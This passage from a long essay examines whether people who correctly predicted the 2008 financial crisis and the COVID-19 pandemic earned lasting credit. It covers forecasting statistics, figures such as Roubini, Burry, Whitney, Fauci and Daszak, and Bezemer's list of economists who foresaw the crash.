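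Banks have not always respected the new arrangements. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone he had hired. British regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018, but he kept his job. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it failed.

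## The view that one correct call proves little: famous crash predictors

Moore and Bowen lost their banking careers after warning their employers. Outside the banks, a few people became famous for predicting trouble, including the economist Nouriel Roubini, the investor Michael Burry and the bank analyst Meredith Whitney. Some researchers argue that forecasters like these get more credit than they deserve, because one correct prediction of a rare event is weak evidence of good judgement and may even be a sign of poor judgement.

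### Why poor forecasters can be right about rare events

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who teach at business schools, made this argument in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). It starts with how people use uncertain evidence. Suppose an economy normally grows by 3 percent a year, and a drop in house sales suggests that it will shrink by 1 percent. Such signals are often wrong. If the signal and the long-run average deserve equal weight, a careful forecaster predicts growth of 1 percent, halfway between them. A forecaster who overreacts ignores the average and predicts a 1 percent decline.

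A forecaster who overreacts and predicts that the economy will shrink looks far-sighted if it does. Most of the time growth turns out closer to 1 percent, and a more careful forecaster does better. But careful forecasters seldom predict anything extreme, so people who overreact are over-represented among those who get a rare event right. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that prizes for the best forecaster of the year could therefore go to "a procession of cranks".

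### The evidence from surveys and experiments

Denrell and Fang tested the idea on seven half-yearly surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005, in which the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. They called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who did better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other economists.

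One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, ran a bank in California. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes his visit to a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation. He was right, and came first in the 2005 ranking, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

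Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and again the people whose extreme predictions came true were on average the worst forecasters. Public forecasters have other reasons to be bold, such as getting on television, but the experiments suggest that some people make extreme predictions even without those rewards.

A reviewer on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data was too little. The reviewer also thought the result followed partly from the method, because anyone who often departs from the average forecast will be far off whenever the outcome is ordinary. That is true, but it is a large part of Denrell and Fang's argument.

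The short period is a more serious weakness, because the United States had no recession or financial crisis between mid-2002 and mid-2005. The threshold for an extreme outcome was also low. If economists expected inflation of 2.5 percent on average, 3.1 percent would count. The surveys are good evidence that bold forecasters were worse at predicting ordinary economic figures, but much weaker evidence about people who studied the mortgage market and warned that it would collapse.

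### Why false alarms have to count

An invented example shows how much the value of a correct warning depends on the forecaster's false alarms. Of 1,000 commentators, 100 are skilled. Half of these warn before a crash, and 5 percent warn in a quiet year. Another 100 commentators warn every year. The other 800 know nothing about crashes, and a random 2 percent of them warn each year. The table shows who correctly warns of a crash, and who remains after a journalist removes everyone who also warned in one earlier quiet year.

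| Group | Number | Warned before the crash | Also silent in the quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Warn every year | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Warn at random | 800 | 16 | 15.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 166 | 63.2 |
| Skilled share | 10% | 30% | 75% |

A correct warning still raises the chance that a commentator is skilled from 10 to 30 percent. But 60 percent of those who were right warn of a crash every year. The journalist can rule out all of them by checking who also warned in a single year without a crash, and this would wrongly exclude only two or three skilled people.

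Checking more quiet years would do little to separate the skilled commentators from the random guessers, because the guessers are nearly always silent. A second crash would help more, since about 25 skilled commentators would have warned of both crashes, but probably none of the guessers would have. Since severe financial crises are usually decades apart, it makes more sense to ask whether a forecaster explained how the crash would happen.

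Few people keep count of how often forecasters are right and wrong. The economist Steven Levitt told the radio programme Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two, so he had to remind her of the other 13. Levitt said that forecasters have good reason to publicise their successes, but nobody gains much by listing their failures.

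Journalists make this worse by looking for forecasters only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) by simulating 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster used the available information as well as possible, while another deliberately made every forecast much too high. Across all outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was about four times as large, at 2.51 against 0.64. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

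Judging people only after disasters can also lead to punishing those who gave no warning. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Higher courts later cleared the scientists, but anyone in their position might now think it safer to raise a false alarm.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends a fairer method, which is to group forecasts by what people predicted. If someone often gives a 10 percent chance of a financial crisis in the coming year, a crisis should follow about one time in ten. But few famous forecasters of the 2008 crash gave probabilities, so their records are harder to score.

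### Nouriel Roubini

Roubini, a professor at New York University, was among the economists who at first expected the wrong crisis. In *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*, Roubini and Setser (2005) doubted that foreign central banks would keep lending the United States enough to cover its trade deficit. They saw a "meaningful risk" that this arrangement would break down before the end of 2006. They expected the dollar, share prices and house prices to fall sharply, and American interest rates to jump. As the crisis unfolded, Setser wrote in *The end of Bretton Woods 2?* that they might prove "partially right", but he accepted that events had taken a different course, with the banks collapsing first while foreign governments were still lending.

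Roubini's next warning was much more accurate. On 7 September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that he saw "essentially a recession coming by next year", according to Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*. He expected falling house prices to hurt the whole economy. *The Man Who Saw It Coming* (Gomstyn, 2008) reports that he also predicted the downfall of subprime lenders and danger for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the banks. The recession began in December 2007, just inside his deadline.

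Roubini had wavered in January 2007, when he called an outright recession "less likely now", according to *The many crises of Nouriel Roubini*, a hostile article from the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank. By September he was back at the IMF to talk about the risk of a hard landing (transcript in IMF 2007). At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting in 2008, he said that a recession had begun in December 2007 and would last four to six quarters. The committee that dates American recessions later chose the same starting month and put the end in June 2009, six quarters after the start.

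Keohane lists several forecasts that Roubini got wrong soon afterwards. In October 2008 Roubini said that hundreds of hedge funds were about to fail, and that officials would need to suspend trading for up to two weeks. Many funds did shut, but the markets stayed open. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended near $80. In March he expected the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, to fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115.

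Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard told Gomstyn that Roubini had "called the recession repeatedly for many years". Roubini denied being a permabear, a commentator who predicts a crash or recession almost every year, and some of his later forecasts support him. In 2014 he joked that people should call him "Dr. Boom" (Fortune, 2014), and the American economy kept growing until the pandemic. But in 2022 he wrongly predicted a long and ugly recession. Two years later he correctly dismissed fears of a hard landing (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026 he expected AI to raise economic growth to 10 percent a year by 2050 (Ma, 2026, *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income*).

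### Michael Burry and Meredith Whitney

Burry's bet against mortgages looked like a mistake before it paid off in 2007. His fund lost about 18 percent in 2006, a good year for American shares, and some clients wanted their money back.

His later record is mixed. He warned of inflation in early 2021, and by mid-2022 American prices were rising by 9 percent a year. In June 2021 he predicted "the mother of all crashes". Shares rose for another six months and then fell by about a quarter, a serious decline but much smaller than the one in 2008. On 31 January 2023 he posted "Sell." on Twitter. The S&P 500 rose by about 17 percent over the rest of the year, and in March he admitted that he had been wrong.

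In November 2025 Burry stopped managing other people's money and started a paid newsletter. He had been betting against Nvidia and Palantir, two companies whose shares had soared in the AI boom. He and Roubini could both be right about AI, because a technology can transform the economy while investors who paid too much for shares get poor returns. But trusting both men because of 2008 does little to help an investor decide whether to buy.

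Whitney became known for a narrower prediction. On 31 October 2007, as an analyst at the investment bank CIBC World Markets, she wrote that Citigroup was short of capital and might have to cut its dividend. Citigroup's share price fell the next day, and in January 2008 it cut the dividend by 41 percent. In July 2009, after starting her own research firm, she recommended Goldman Sachs shares, which rose strongly over the next few months.

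She then turned to municipal bonds, a market she was less known for. In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that American cities, counties and other local borrowers could have 50 to 100 sizeable defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors would have to worry about this within 12 months. Alarmed investors pulled billions out of municipal bond funds and missed a return of about 10 percent in 2011.

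Defaults on the scale Whitney described did not follow. Detroit's bankruptcy in 2013, the largest by an American city, involved about $18 billion of debt. Puerto Rico, which owed about $70 billion, began to default in 2015, but that was nearly five years after her warning. A 2011 *New York Times* headline collected by Lerch and colleagues, "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds", shows how a reputation from one subject can carry over to another. Whitney opened a hedge fund in 2013 and closed it two years later, after it lost money and its main backer sued to get its investment back.

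### Fame and income without office

All three gained an audience and ways to earn money from it. By November 2008 Roubini had a business advising governments and companies around the world. He also testified to Congress, and Keohane writes that he advised heads of state. But he worked at the White House and the Treasury before the crisis and has not held a post at either since. Newspapers mentioned him far more often than they mentioned Rajan, who beat him in The Economist's poll of economists.

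None of the three took public office after the crash, and none of their proposals led to an important law or rule, whereas Warren's led to the consumer bureau. Whitney could move share and bond prices, and Burry could make headlines with one word, but officials gave neither of them any power. The complaint that one correct call brings too much influence therefore applies more to television and investing than to government.

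### When a warning is worth heeding at long odds

A forecaster who is usually wrong about crashes can still give useful warnings, because crashes are so expensive. Suppose a crash would cost $1,000 billion, and a $20 billion precaution would halve the damage. The precaution would save $500 billion if the crash came, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of a crash is above 4 percent. If one in ten of a forecaster's warnings comes true, a government should act on all of them, even though nine in ten will look like mistakes.

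Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo make a related argument about pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). A few enormous outbreaks account for most of the deaths, so a single best guess about the next one is of little use. They think governments should prepare for the worst outcomes instead of waiting for an accurate forecast. Taleb is famous for warning about rare disasters, and Denrell has wondered whether his admirers, too, are overly impressed by "a few hits".

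This defence does not help people who warn every year. If crashes happen in 5 percent of years, the precaution in the example is worth taking every year, whatever commentators say. A warning is useful only if crashes are more common after it than at other times, and nobody can check that without counting the false alarms.

Investors have a better excuse for being wrong often, because clients care how much they make, not how many bets succeed. Suppose a fund pays $2 million a year for insurance against a crash, and in the fifth year it pays out $100 million. The fund was wrong for four years and still made $90 million. Denrell accepts that one success can bring huge gains, but replies that people who then rely heavily on the same person probably won't profit from doing so. Burry's clients did very well in 2007, but anyone who sold their shares on his advice in January 2023 missed a large rise.

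False alarms also hurt some people more than others. Tichy points out that a commentator who predicts a financial crisis in a good year has little to fear, because nobody notices. Burry had to keep paying for his insurance while he waited, and Moore lost his job. People are less likely to give a warning casually when they have something to lose, so their warnings deserve more attention. But overconfident people will take the risk too.

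## The view that vindication makes enemies: pandemic experts after COVID-19

Unlike Roubini, Burry and Whitney, who did not have to manage the crash they had predicted, several people who had warned of a pandemic helped to fight COVID-19, and a large part of the American public turned on them. In a May 2020 YouGov poll, 28 percent of Americans said that Bill Gates wanted to use vaccines to put microchips in people. In August 2026 a Senate committee voted to hold Anthony Fauci, the best-known American health official of the pandemic, in contempt of Congress. These cases support the view that vindication makes enemies, but both men also had money or power during the pandemic, and some experts who had warned just as clearly attracted much less hostility.

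### Gates and Osterholm, two warners outside government

In his 2015 talk, Gates said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would probably be an infectious virus rather than a war. He asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical workers, faster vaccine research and regular exercises, which he called "germ games". When COVID-19 came, his foundation committed about $1.75 billion to the response by the end of 2020, much of it for vaccines, tests and treatments.

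False stories about Gates spread within weeks. The *New York Times* reported in April 2020 that conspiracy theories linking him to the virus had been mentioned 1.2 million times on television and social media since February. The attacks grew after he criticised President Trump for halting American payments to the World Health Organization. In the YouGov poll, 44 percent of Republicans believed the microchip story, compared with 19 percent of Democrats.

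Gates kept his fortune and his foundation, which announced in 2025 that it would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and then close. But he lost influence over the American government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had published a bestseller in 2021 attacking Gates and Fauci, became health secretary in February 2025. That June, Kennedy said the United States would stop funding Gavi, a vaccine alliance that Gates's foundation had helped create. Gates's meetings with Jeffrey Epstein, which were unrelated to his pandemic warning, also damaged his reputation.

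Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had warned of a pandemic for longer than Gates. He described the likely shortages and economic damage in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2005 and again in his 2017 book *Deadliest Enemy*, though he mostly expected influenza. On Joe Rogan's podcast in March 2020, he said that COVID-19 could kill more than 480,000 Americans within months. US deaths passed that number in February 2021.

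Osterholm advised Joe Biden's team between the election and the inauguration but never ran any part of the response. He also made mistakes, as in January 2021, when he compared a new variant to a Category 5 hurricane and expected the worst surge yet within 14 weeks. National case numbers mostly fell that spring as vaccination spread. He still kept his post and his audience. In 2025 he published another book on pandemics and started the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews the evidence on vaccines independently of Kennedy's department. He passes the test for lasting influence in public attention and professional standing, but not in office.

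### Anthony Fauci

Fauci led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main American funder of research on infections, from 1984 to 2022. In a speech in January 2017, he said the incoming Trump administration would undoubtedly face a surprise outbreak. Three years later he joined the White House task force on COVID-19, and then became Biden's chief medical adviser. He has since taught at Georgetown University.

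Anthony Fauci needed bodyguards from the first months of the pandemic. In 2022 a court sentenced a man to just over three years in prison for threatening to kill Fauci and his family. On 20 January 2025 Biden pardoned Fauci for any federal offences he may have committed since 2014, and within days Trump cancelled Fauci's security detail.

Some senators still want to prosecute Fauci. In June 2026 Rand Paul argued that a court could overturn his pardon because it names no crime and covers ten years, as Pugh and Head (2026) report in *'Challenge in court'*. Ron Johnson said he was "pretty certain" that research Fauci had funded caused the pandemic. At a hearing on 29 July, Fauci refused more than 100 times to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The committee's Republican majority then voted to hold him in contempt over Democratic opposition, as Boggs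 (2026) reports in *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Fauci in contempt of Congress*.

The contempt charge matters because the pardon does not cover anything Fauci did after Biden signed it. Paul's supporters can reasonably ask what Fauci had to fear from answering, given the pardon. Brandenburg (2026), in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, replies that prosecutors could have treated any difference between Fauci's new and old answers as a new crime. Brandenburg is hardly neutral, since he runs the Georgetown institute where Fauci is a scholar. His legal argument is easier to check. An 1857 law requires the whole Senate to vote before it refers a contempt case to prosecutors, and only the committee had voted.

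Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, can decide whether to bring a charge or leave that to a grand jury, according to The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done* (2026). Three weeks after the vote, officials in Trump's administration were delaying the case because they doubted it would stand up in court, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). In late September, Brandenburg was still asking what the department would do. No court has found that Fauci broke the law.

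David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty on 18 August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) reports that he used a private email account to keep discussions of coronavirus research grants out of reach of public records laws. Prosecutors did not charge Fauci in that case. The plea establishes that a senior official hid records, which gives people good reason to distrust his office, but it does not show where the virus came from.

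### Peter Daszak and the Wuhan laboratory

Peter Daszak came closer than Gates or Fauci to naming the actual threat. He led EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that had spent years collecting coronaviruses from bats in China. In 2018 he helped the WHO add "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. In February 2020 he wrote in the *New York Times* that Disease X had arrived.

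His partner in this research was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic began. EcoHealth had passed the institute about $600,000 from an NIAID grant. In early 2020 Daszak helped to organise a letter in *The Lancet* in which 27 scientists condemned suggestions that the virus had an unnatural origin. The scientists declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure from Daszak more than a year later. By then many people thought he had tried to prevent an investigation of his own collaborators.

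Daszak is the only one of these warners the government has formally punished. In May 2024 the health department, then under Biden, suspended EcoHealth's funding. It found that the group had filed a progress report almost two years late, had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus grew unexpectedly well, and had not adequately supervised the Wuhan laboratory. EcoHealth disputed these findings. In January 2025 its board dismissed Daszak, and the department barred him and the group from federal funding for five years. The department did not find that the research had caused the pandemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NIAID is part, had said the viruses in the reported experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

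Daszak also faces accusations that remain untested in court. The Justice Department is investigating EcoHealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecohealth Alliance Faces Criminal DOJ Probe After Funding Risky Wuhan Lab Research* (2026). The indictment of Morens mentions an unnamed "co-conspirator 1", and CBS News reports that emails released by House Republicans indicate this is Daszak. Prosecutors had not charged him in that case by 20 August 2026, according to *Former Top Fauci Adviser Pleads Guilty to Charges* (2026).

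### How Event 201 became evidence of a plot

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a pandemic exercise in New York called Event 201. Fifteen people from business, government and public health played an emergency board. They watched invented news reports about a new coronavirus that had spread from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil, and discussed travel bans, shortages of medical supplies, finance and false rumours. In the scenario the virus killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers broadcast the event online and published seven recommendations, including one to work with media companies against misinformation.

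The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill less than two months later. Rumours that the organisers had predicted or planned the outbreak spread so fast that the Johns Hopkins centre issued a statement on 24 January 2020. The centre explained that the exercise was not a forecast and that its model did not fit the new virus. That August, the online film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* presented Event 201 to a large audience as a sign that the pandemic had been known about in advance.

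People who believed this relied on facts that might have earned the organisers credit. The exercise had featured the right kind of virus and many of the right problems, and one of its sponsors then paid for vaccines. Believers concluded that the organisers must have known. By this reasoning, the more accurate a warning is, the more suspicious it is. The belief is also hard to rebut because the organisers had recommended fighting misinformation, so their denials looked like part of the plan. Burry faced similar but milder suspicion when investigators demanded his emails after he profited from the crash.

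The reasoning doesn't account for how often experts held such exercises. The same centre had run one about an engineered virus in May 2018, and the American health department spent much of 2019 rehearsing for an influenza pandemic that started in China. Coronaviruses were an obvious subject after the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012. If an unplanned pandemic had a 10 percent chance of following soon after an exercise about the same kind of virus, and a planned one was certain to, the exercise would make a plot about ten times as likely as it had seemed before. A one-in-a-million chance would rise to one in 100,000. Even that is too high, since people planning a secret attack would have little reason to rehearse it on a public broadcast.

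The accusations did little harm to the organisers' careers. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins centre, advised the Biden administration on COVID-19 and then returned as the centre's director. Avril Haines, one of the players, became Biden's director of national intelligence.

### Trust in scientists and doctors

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's interest. The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

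| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87 | 91 | 85 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 86 | 61 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 88 | 66 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 90 | 65 |

Confidence in scientists fell by 24 points among Republicans between 2020 and 2023, but by only 5 points among Democrats. It has since recovered a little, and about two-thirds of Republicans still have at least a fair amount. The parties differ more over medical scientists when Pew counts only strong confidence. In December 2021, 44 percent of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in them, compared with 15 percent of Republicans.

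Doctors lost trust too. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 Americans in all 50 states and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. Most doctors had not publicly predicted a pandemic, so vindication cannot explain this fall.

Opinion of Fauci himself changed much faster. The health research group KFF found that 77 percent of Republicans trusted him for information about the virus in April 2020, but only 48 percent did by September. Democrats trusted him slightly more in September than in April. If people had lost trust in Fauci because events proved him right, Democrats should have lost trust in him too.

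### What else could explain the hostility

Anger at lockdowns and mandates is one alternative explanation, and it fits the timing fairly well, since Republicans' trust in Fauci fell during the first summer of restrictions. Vaccine mandates came too late to explain that fall, but they may have contributed to the next one. Pew's figure for all adults dropped from 84 percent in November 2020 to 77 percent in December 2021, and many employers and governments began requiring vaccination during that period.

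People who enforced the rules faced hostility whether or not they had warned of anything. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that 57 percent of the local health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. Few of the officials in those departments had been known outside their own counties before the pandemic. Scientists who only talked about the virus in public also faced hostility. *Nature* surveyed 321 of them in 2021, and 15 percent said they had received death threats. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower.

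Experts' mistakes gave people better reasons for distrust. In March 2020 Fauci said on *60 Minutes* that Americans had no reason to walk around in masks, and within a month the government was recommending them. That December he told the *New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity partly because polls showed that more Americans would accept a vaccine. This was worse than an honest error, because he had adjusted a scientific estimate to suit his audience. But mistakes alone do not explain who became a target, since Osterholm made some serious ones and kept his reputation.

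The unsettled dispute over the virus's origin explains most of what happened to Daszak and much of the case against Fauci since 2021. Brandenburg writes that the NIH and the intelligence agencies point to a natural origin, but the agencies are divided, and in January 2025 the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory accident was more likely. In a 2012 article, Fauci considered the possibility that research on dangerous viruses could start a pandemic, and argued that the benefits outweighed the risk. If such research in Wuhan caused COVID-19, critics could fairly say that some of the warners had helped to bring about the disaster they warned of.

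Trust in science had also been splitting along party lines for decades. In 1975 Gallup found that 72 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of Democrats had confidence in science. By 2021 the figures were 45 and 79 percent. In 2012 the sociologist Gordon Gauchat showed that conservatives' trust in science had declined since the 1970s. Such a slow trend cannot explain why Fauci lost the trust of so many Republicans in five months, but it made them more willing to follow Trump when he began to attack Fauci in 2020.

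By 2026 the hostility had spread to scientists who had made no famous warnings. Federal officials charged two virologists over samples they had brought back from a disease outbreak in Africa, as Houghton and Allen (2026) describe in *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*. The scientists they interviewed said the samples were inactivated and harmless, and saw the arrests as harassment. According to Brandenburg, investigators were also searching the records of at least eight scientists for evidence of a laboratory leak.

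Staying out of government protected some of the people who had warned of a pandemic. Laurie Garrett, who had predicted new epidemics since the 1990s, became a frequent commentator and did not face a congressional investigation. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, called for urgent action in January 2020 and later wrote a bestseller about the government's failures. Gates never held office either, but he was attacked while paying for vaccines on a scale few governments could match. Visible power over the response seems to have drawn more hostility than a government post did, though this conclusion rests on a handful of people.

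Correct warnings made some of the attacks more persuasive. The stories about Gates took much of their material from his 2015 talk and Event 201, both of which people could watch online. Fauci's 2017 speech made little difference to the attacks on him, since his critics talk about masks, lockdowns and Wuhan and seldom mention it.

### The Great Barrington authors

Some of the critics believe that they were the ones who gave the correct warning. On 4 October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford published the Great Barrington Declaration, in which they argued that lockdowns were doing severe damage, especially to children and the poor. The old were at least a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young, so the three wanted governments to concentrate on protecting the old while everyone else returned to normal life. Infections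 among everyone else would build up immunity until the virus could no longer spread easily.

Four days later Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, wrote to Fauci calling the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asking for a "devastating published take down" of their argument. Bhattacharya believes this shows officials suppressed a scientific debate so they could claim that scientists agreed. At his Senate hearing in 2025 he said that "dissent is the very essence of science". He and Kulldorff had also joined a lawsuit accusing the government of pressing social media companies to censor them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether censorship had taken place.

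Later evidence supports part of the declaration. Children lost a great deal of learning while schools were closed. Sweden, which kept most primary schools open and avoided strict lockdowns, had fewer excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 than most of Europe, but its death rate from COVID-19 in 2020 was about ten times Norway's.

The main objection was that nobody knew how to keep old people safe while the virus spread freely around them. Suppose 50 million older people each have a 5 percent chance of dying if they catch it. If one in five of them catch it despite the protection, 500,000 die. Many scientists raised this objection at the time in a reply called the John Snow Memorandum. The timing was also unlucky, because vaccines arrived two months later, and people who had avoided infection until then could gain immunity much more safely.

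Bhattacharya's forecasting record is mixed. In March 2020 he and a colleague suggested in the *Wall Street Journal* that the virus might be far less deadly than officials feared, and raised the possibility that it would kill 20,000 to 40,000 Americans. More than a million died. He was right that long closures would be harmful, but he badly underestimated the disease.

The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH, Collins's old job, in March 2025 by 53 votes to 47. He now oversees the institute that Fauci used to run. In February 2026 the administration also put him in temporary charge of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main public health agency. Kulldorff had lost his post at Harvard after refusing a COVID-19 vaccine. He chaired the government's vaccine advisory committee in 2025 and then took a senior job in the health department, while Gupta stayed at Oxford.

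Bhattacharya and Kulldorff rose further in government than any of the experts who had warned of a pandemic, but only because Trump won in 2024. Opponents of austerity similarly had to wait for politicians who agreed with them. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff cannot pass the test for lasting influence until Trump's term ends in January 2029 and a new president takes office.

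## Who actually foresaw the two crises?

The scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration and their critics still disagree about who gave the correct warning on COVID-19, and economists have had a similar argument about 2008. Dean Baker and Steve Keen deserved much more credit from their profession than they got if they described the financial crisis accurately in advance, but not much more if they only noticed, as many others did, that house prices were too high.

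### Five things a warning can get right

A warning can be right about whether something will go wrong, how the trouble will start and spread, when it will come, how big it will be, and what to do about it. The first is the easiest to get right, because recessions and outbreaks always come eventually. The second is harder because there are so many wrong answers. Timing matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to sell a house, but less to someone writing rules for banks. A government can use the likely size to decide how much to spend on precautions, and a good remedy can help even if the predicted date is wrong.

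Few people do well on all five. Rajan described how trouble could spread to the banks, but he gave no date and thought the chance was small. The economists who expected the dollar to collapse were right that a crisis was coming but wrong about how it would happen.

### Dirk Bezemer's list

In December 2008 Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said he did not know anyone who had predicted the crisis. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, went looking for people who had. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) includes only people who had made a public prediction, explained how they reached it, said how falling house prices would cause a recession, and given at least a rough date.

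Twelve people passed, including Baker, Keen, Wynne Godley, Nouriel Roubini and Robert Shiller. The others were Michael Hudson, a professor in Missouri; Fred Harrison, a British writer on land prices; Jakob Brøchner Madsen and his student Jens Kjaer Sørensen in Copenhagen; the investor Eric Janszen; the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer; and the stockbroker Peter Schiff.

Bezemer reasoned that if these twelve had just been lucky, they would have had little theory in common. He concluded that they shared an "accounting" view of the economy, which follows debts and flows of money between households, firms, banks and the government.

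Godley's version rests on a simple rule. One part of the economy can spend more than its income only if another part spends less, so:

private balance = government deficit + current account balance

The private balance is what households and firms earn after tax, minus what they spend. It equals the government deficit plus the current account balance, which is roughly exports minus imports. If the government runs a deficit of 2 percent of GDP and the country has a current account deficit of 5 percent, the private balance is 2 − 5 = −3, so households and firms are spending 3 percent of GDP more than they earn after tax. Anyone who forecasts steady growth on these figures also assumes that households and firms will keep borrowing or selling assets to fund the extra spending. If lenders stop, total spending falls unless the government or foreigners spend more.

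Many official forecasters used models without this check. Bezemer's example, a model from the consultancy Macroeconomic Advisers, had about 600 variables but no separate financial sector. In September 2007, three months before the American recession began, the firm's chairman put the chance of one below 50 percent.

### What Baker, Godley and Schiff wrote

Baker gave the most detailed forecast in *Recession Looms for the U.S. Economy in 2007* (2006). He pointed out that house prices had risen by more than 50 percent after inflation since 1997, while rents had barely outpaced inflation. In 2005 homeowners had borrowed more than $600 billion against their houses. He expected that as prices fell, homeowners would lose this source of money and spend less, which would "likely push the economy into recession". The table compares some of his figures with what happened.

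| Measure | Baker's forecast for 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.7% | about +2% |
| Jobs | 1.2 million lost | about 1 million gained |
| Unemployment at the end of the year | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| New homes started | 1.67 million | 1.36 million |
| Federal Reserve's main interest rate at the end of the year | 4.0% | 4.25% |

Baker predicted the recession about a year too early. In the discussion below EconoSpeak's *Did Heterodox Economists Do Better At "Calling It" Than Mainstream Ones?* (2009), the economist Barkley Rosser explains that a cheap dollar and growth abroad raised American exports enough to delay it. Baker also underestimated the housing slump. He thought builders would probably start 1.5 to 1.6 million homes in 2008, but they started about 0.9 million. He wrote only one sentence about the banks, saying that defaults would put "severe strains" on firms that held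 a lot of mortgage debt, and he did not describe a run on those firms.

Godley's team was more cautious. In *The U.S. Economy*, published by the Levy Economics Institute in April 2007, they expected growth to slow almost to zero by 2008 and then recover towards 3 percent in 2009 and 2010, while unemployment stayed high. They added that this was not "a point forecast in which we strongly believe". They were right about unemployment, but output fell by more than 4 percent. Their main remedy was a larger government deficit, which they thought would have to reach 4.6 percent of GDP in 2010 to sustain growth. The federal deficit that year was almost 9 percent of GDP, and the economy was still weak.

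Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued on Noahpinion in 2015 that no model had forecast the crisis, and that anyone who predicts a crash every year or two will eventually be right. In *Not All Macro Models Failed to Predict the Crisis*, written for the Levy Institute, Nikiforos replied that Godley had used a formal model. In 1999 Godley warned of "a severe and unusually protracted recession" if private spending fell back to its normal relationship with income. Nikiforos thinks this describes both the recession of 2001 and the one that began in 2007. But the 2001 recession was short and mild, unlike the later one, and a warning that can be applied to both is hard to prove wrong.

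Schiff came closer to describing a banking crisis. In August 2006 he said on television, "I see a real financial crisis coming for the United States." In his book *Crash Proof*, published early in 2007, he predicted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would fail. He also expected the dollar to collapse, but it rose during the panic. Rosser's readers complained that Schiff had been predicting a catastrophe for years.

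### What the list shows

Bezemer listed only people who had explained how falling house prices would cause a recession. They did not have to foresee that banks would fail, so someone who expected an ordinary recession could qualify. He left out Rajan and Claudio Borio because they gave no date, although they had thought harder than most of the twelve people he listed about how banks and markets could fail together.

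Some of the dates he accepted were very vague. Richebächer wrote in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", and Janszen wrote in 2006 that a recession would come "within years". Harrison did much better, expecting the British property market to turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008. It began to fall in November 2007.

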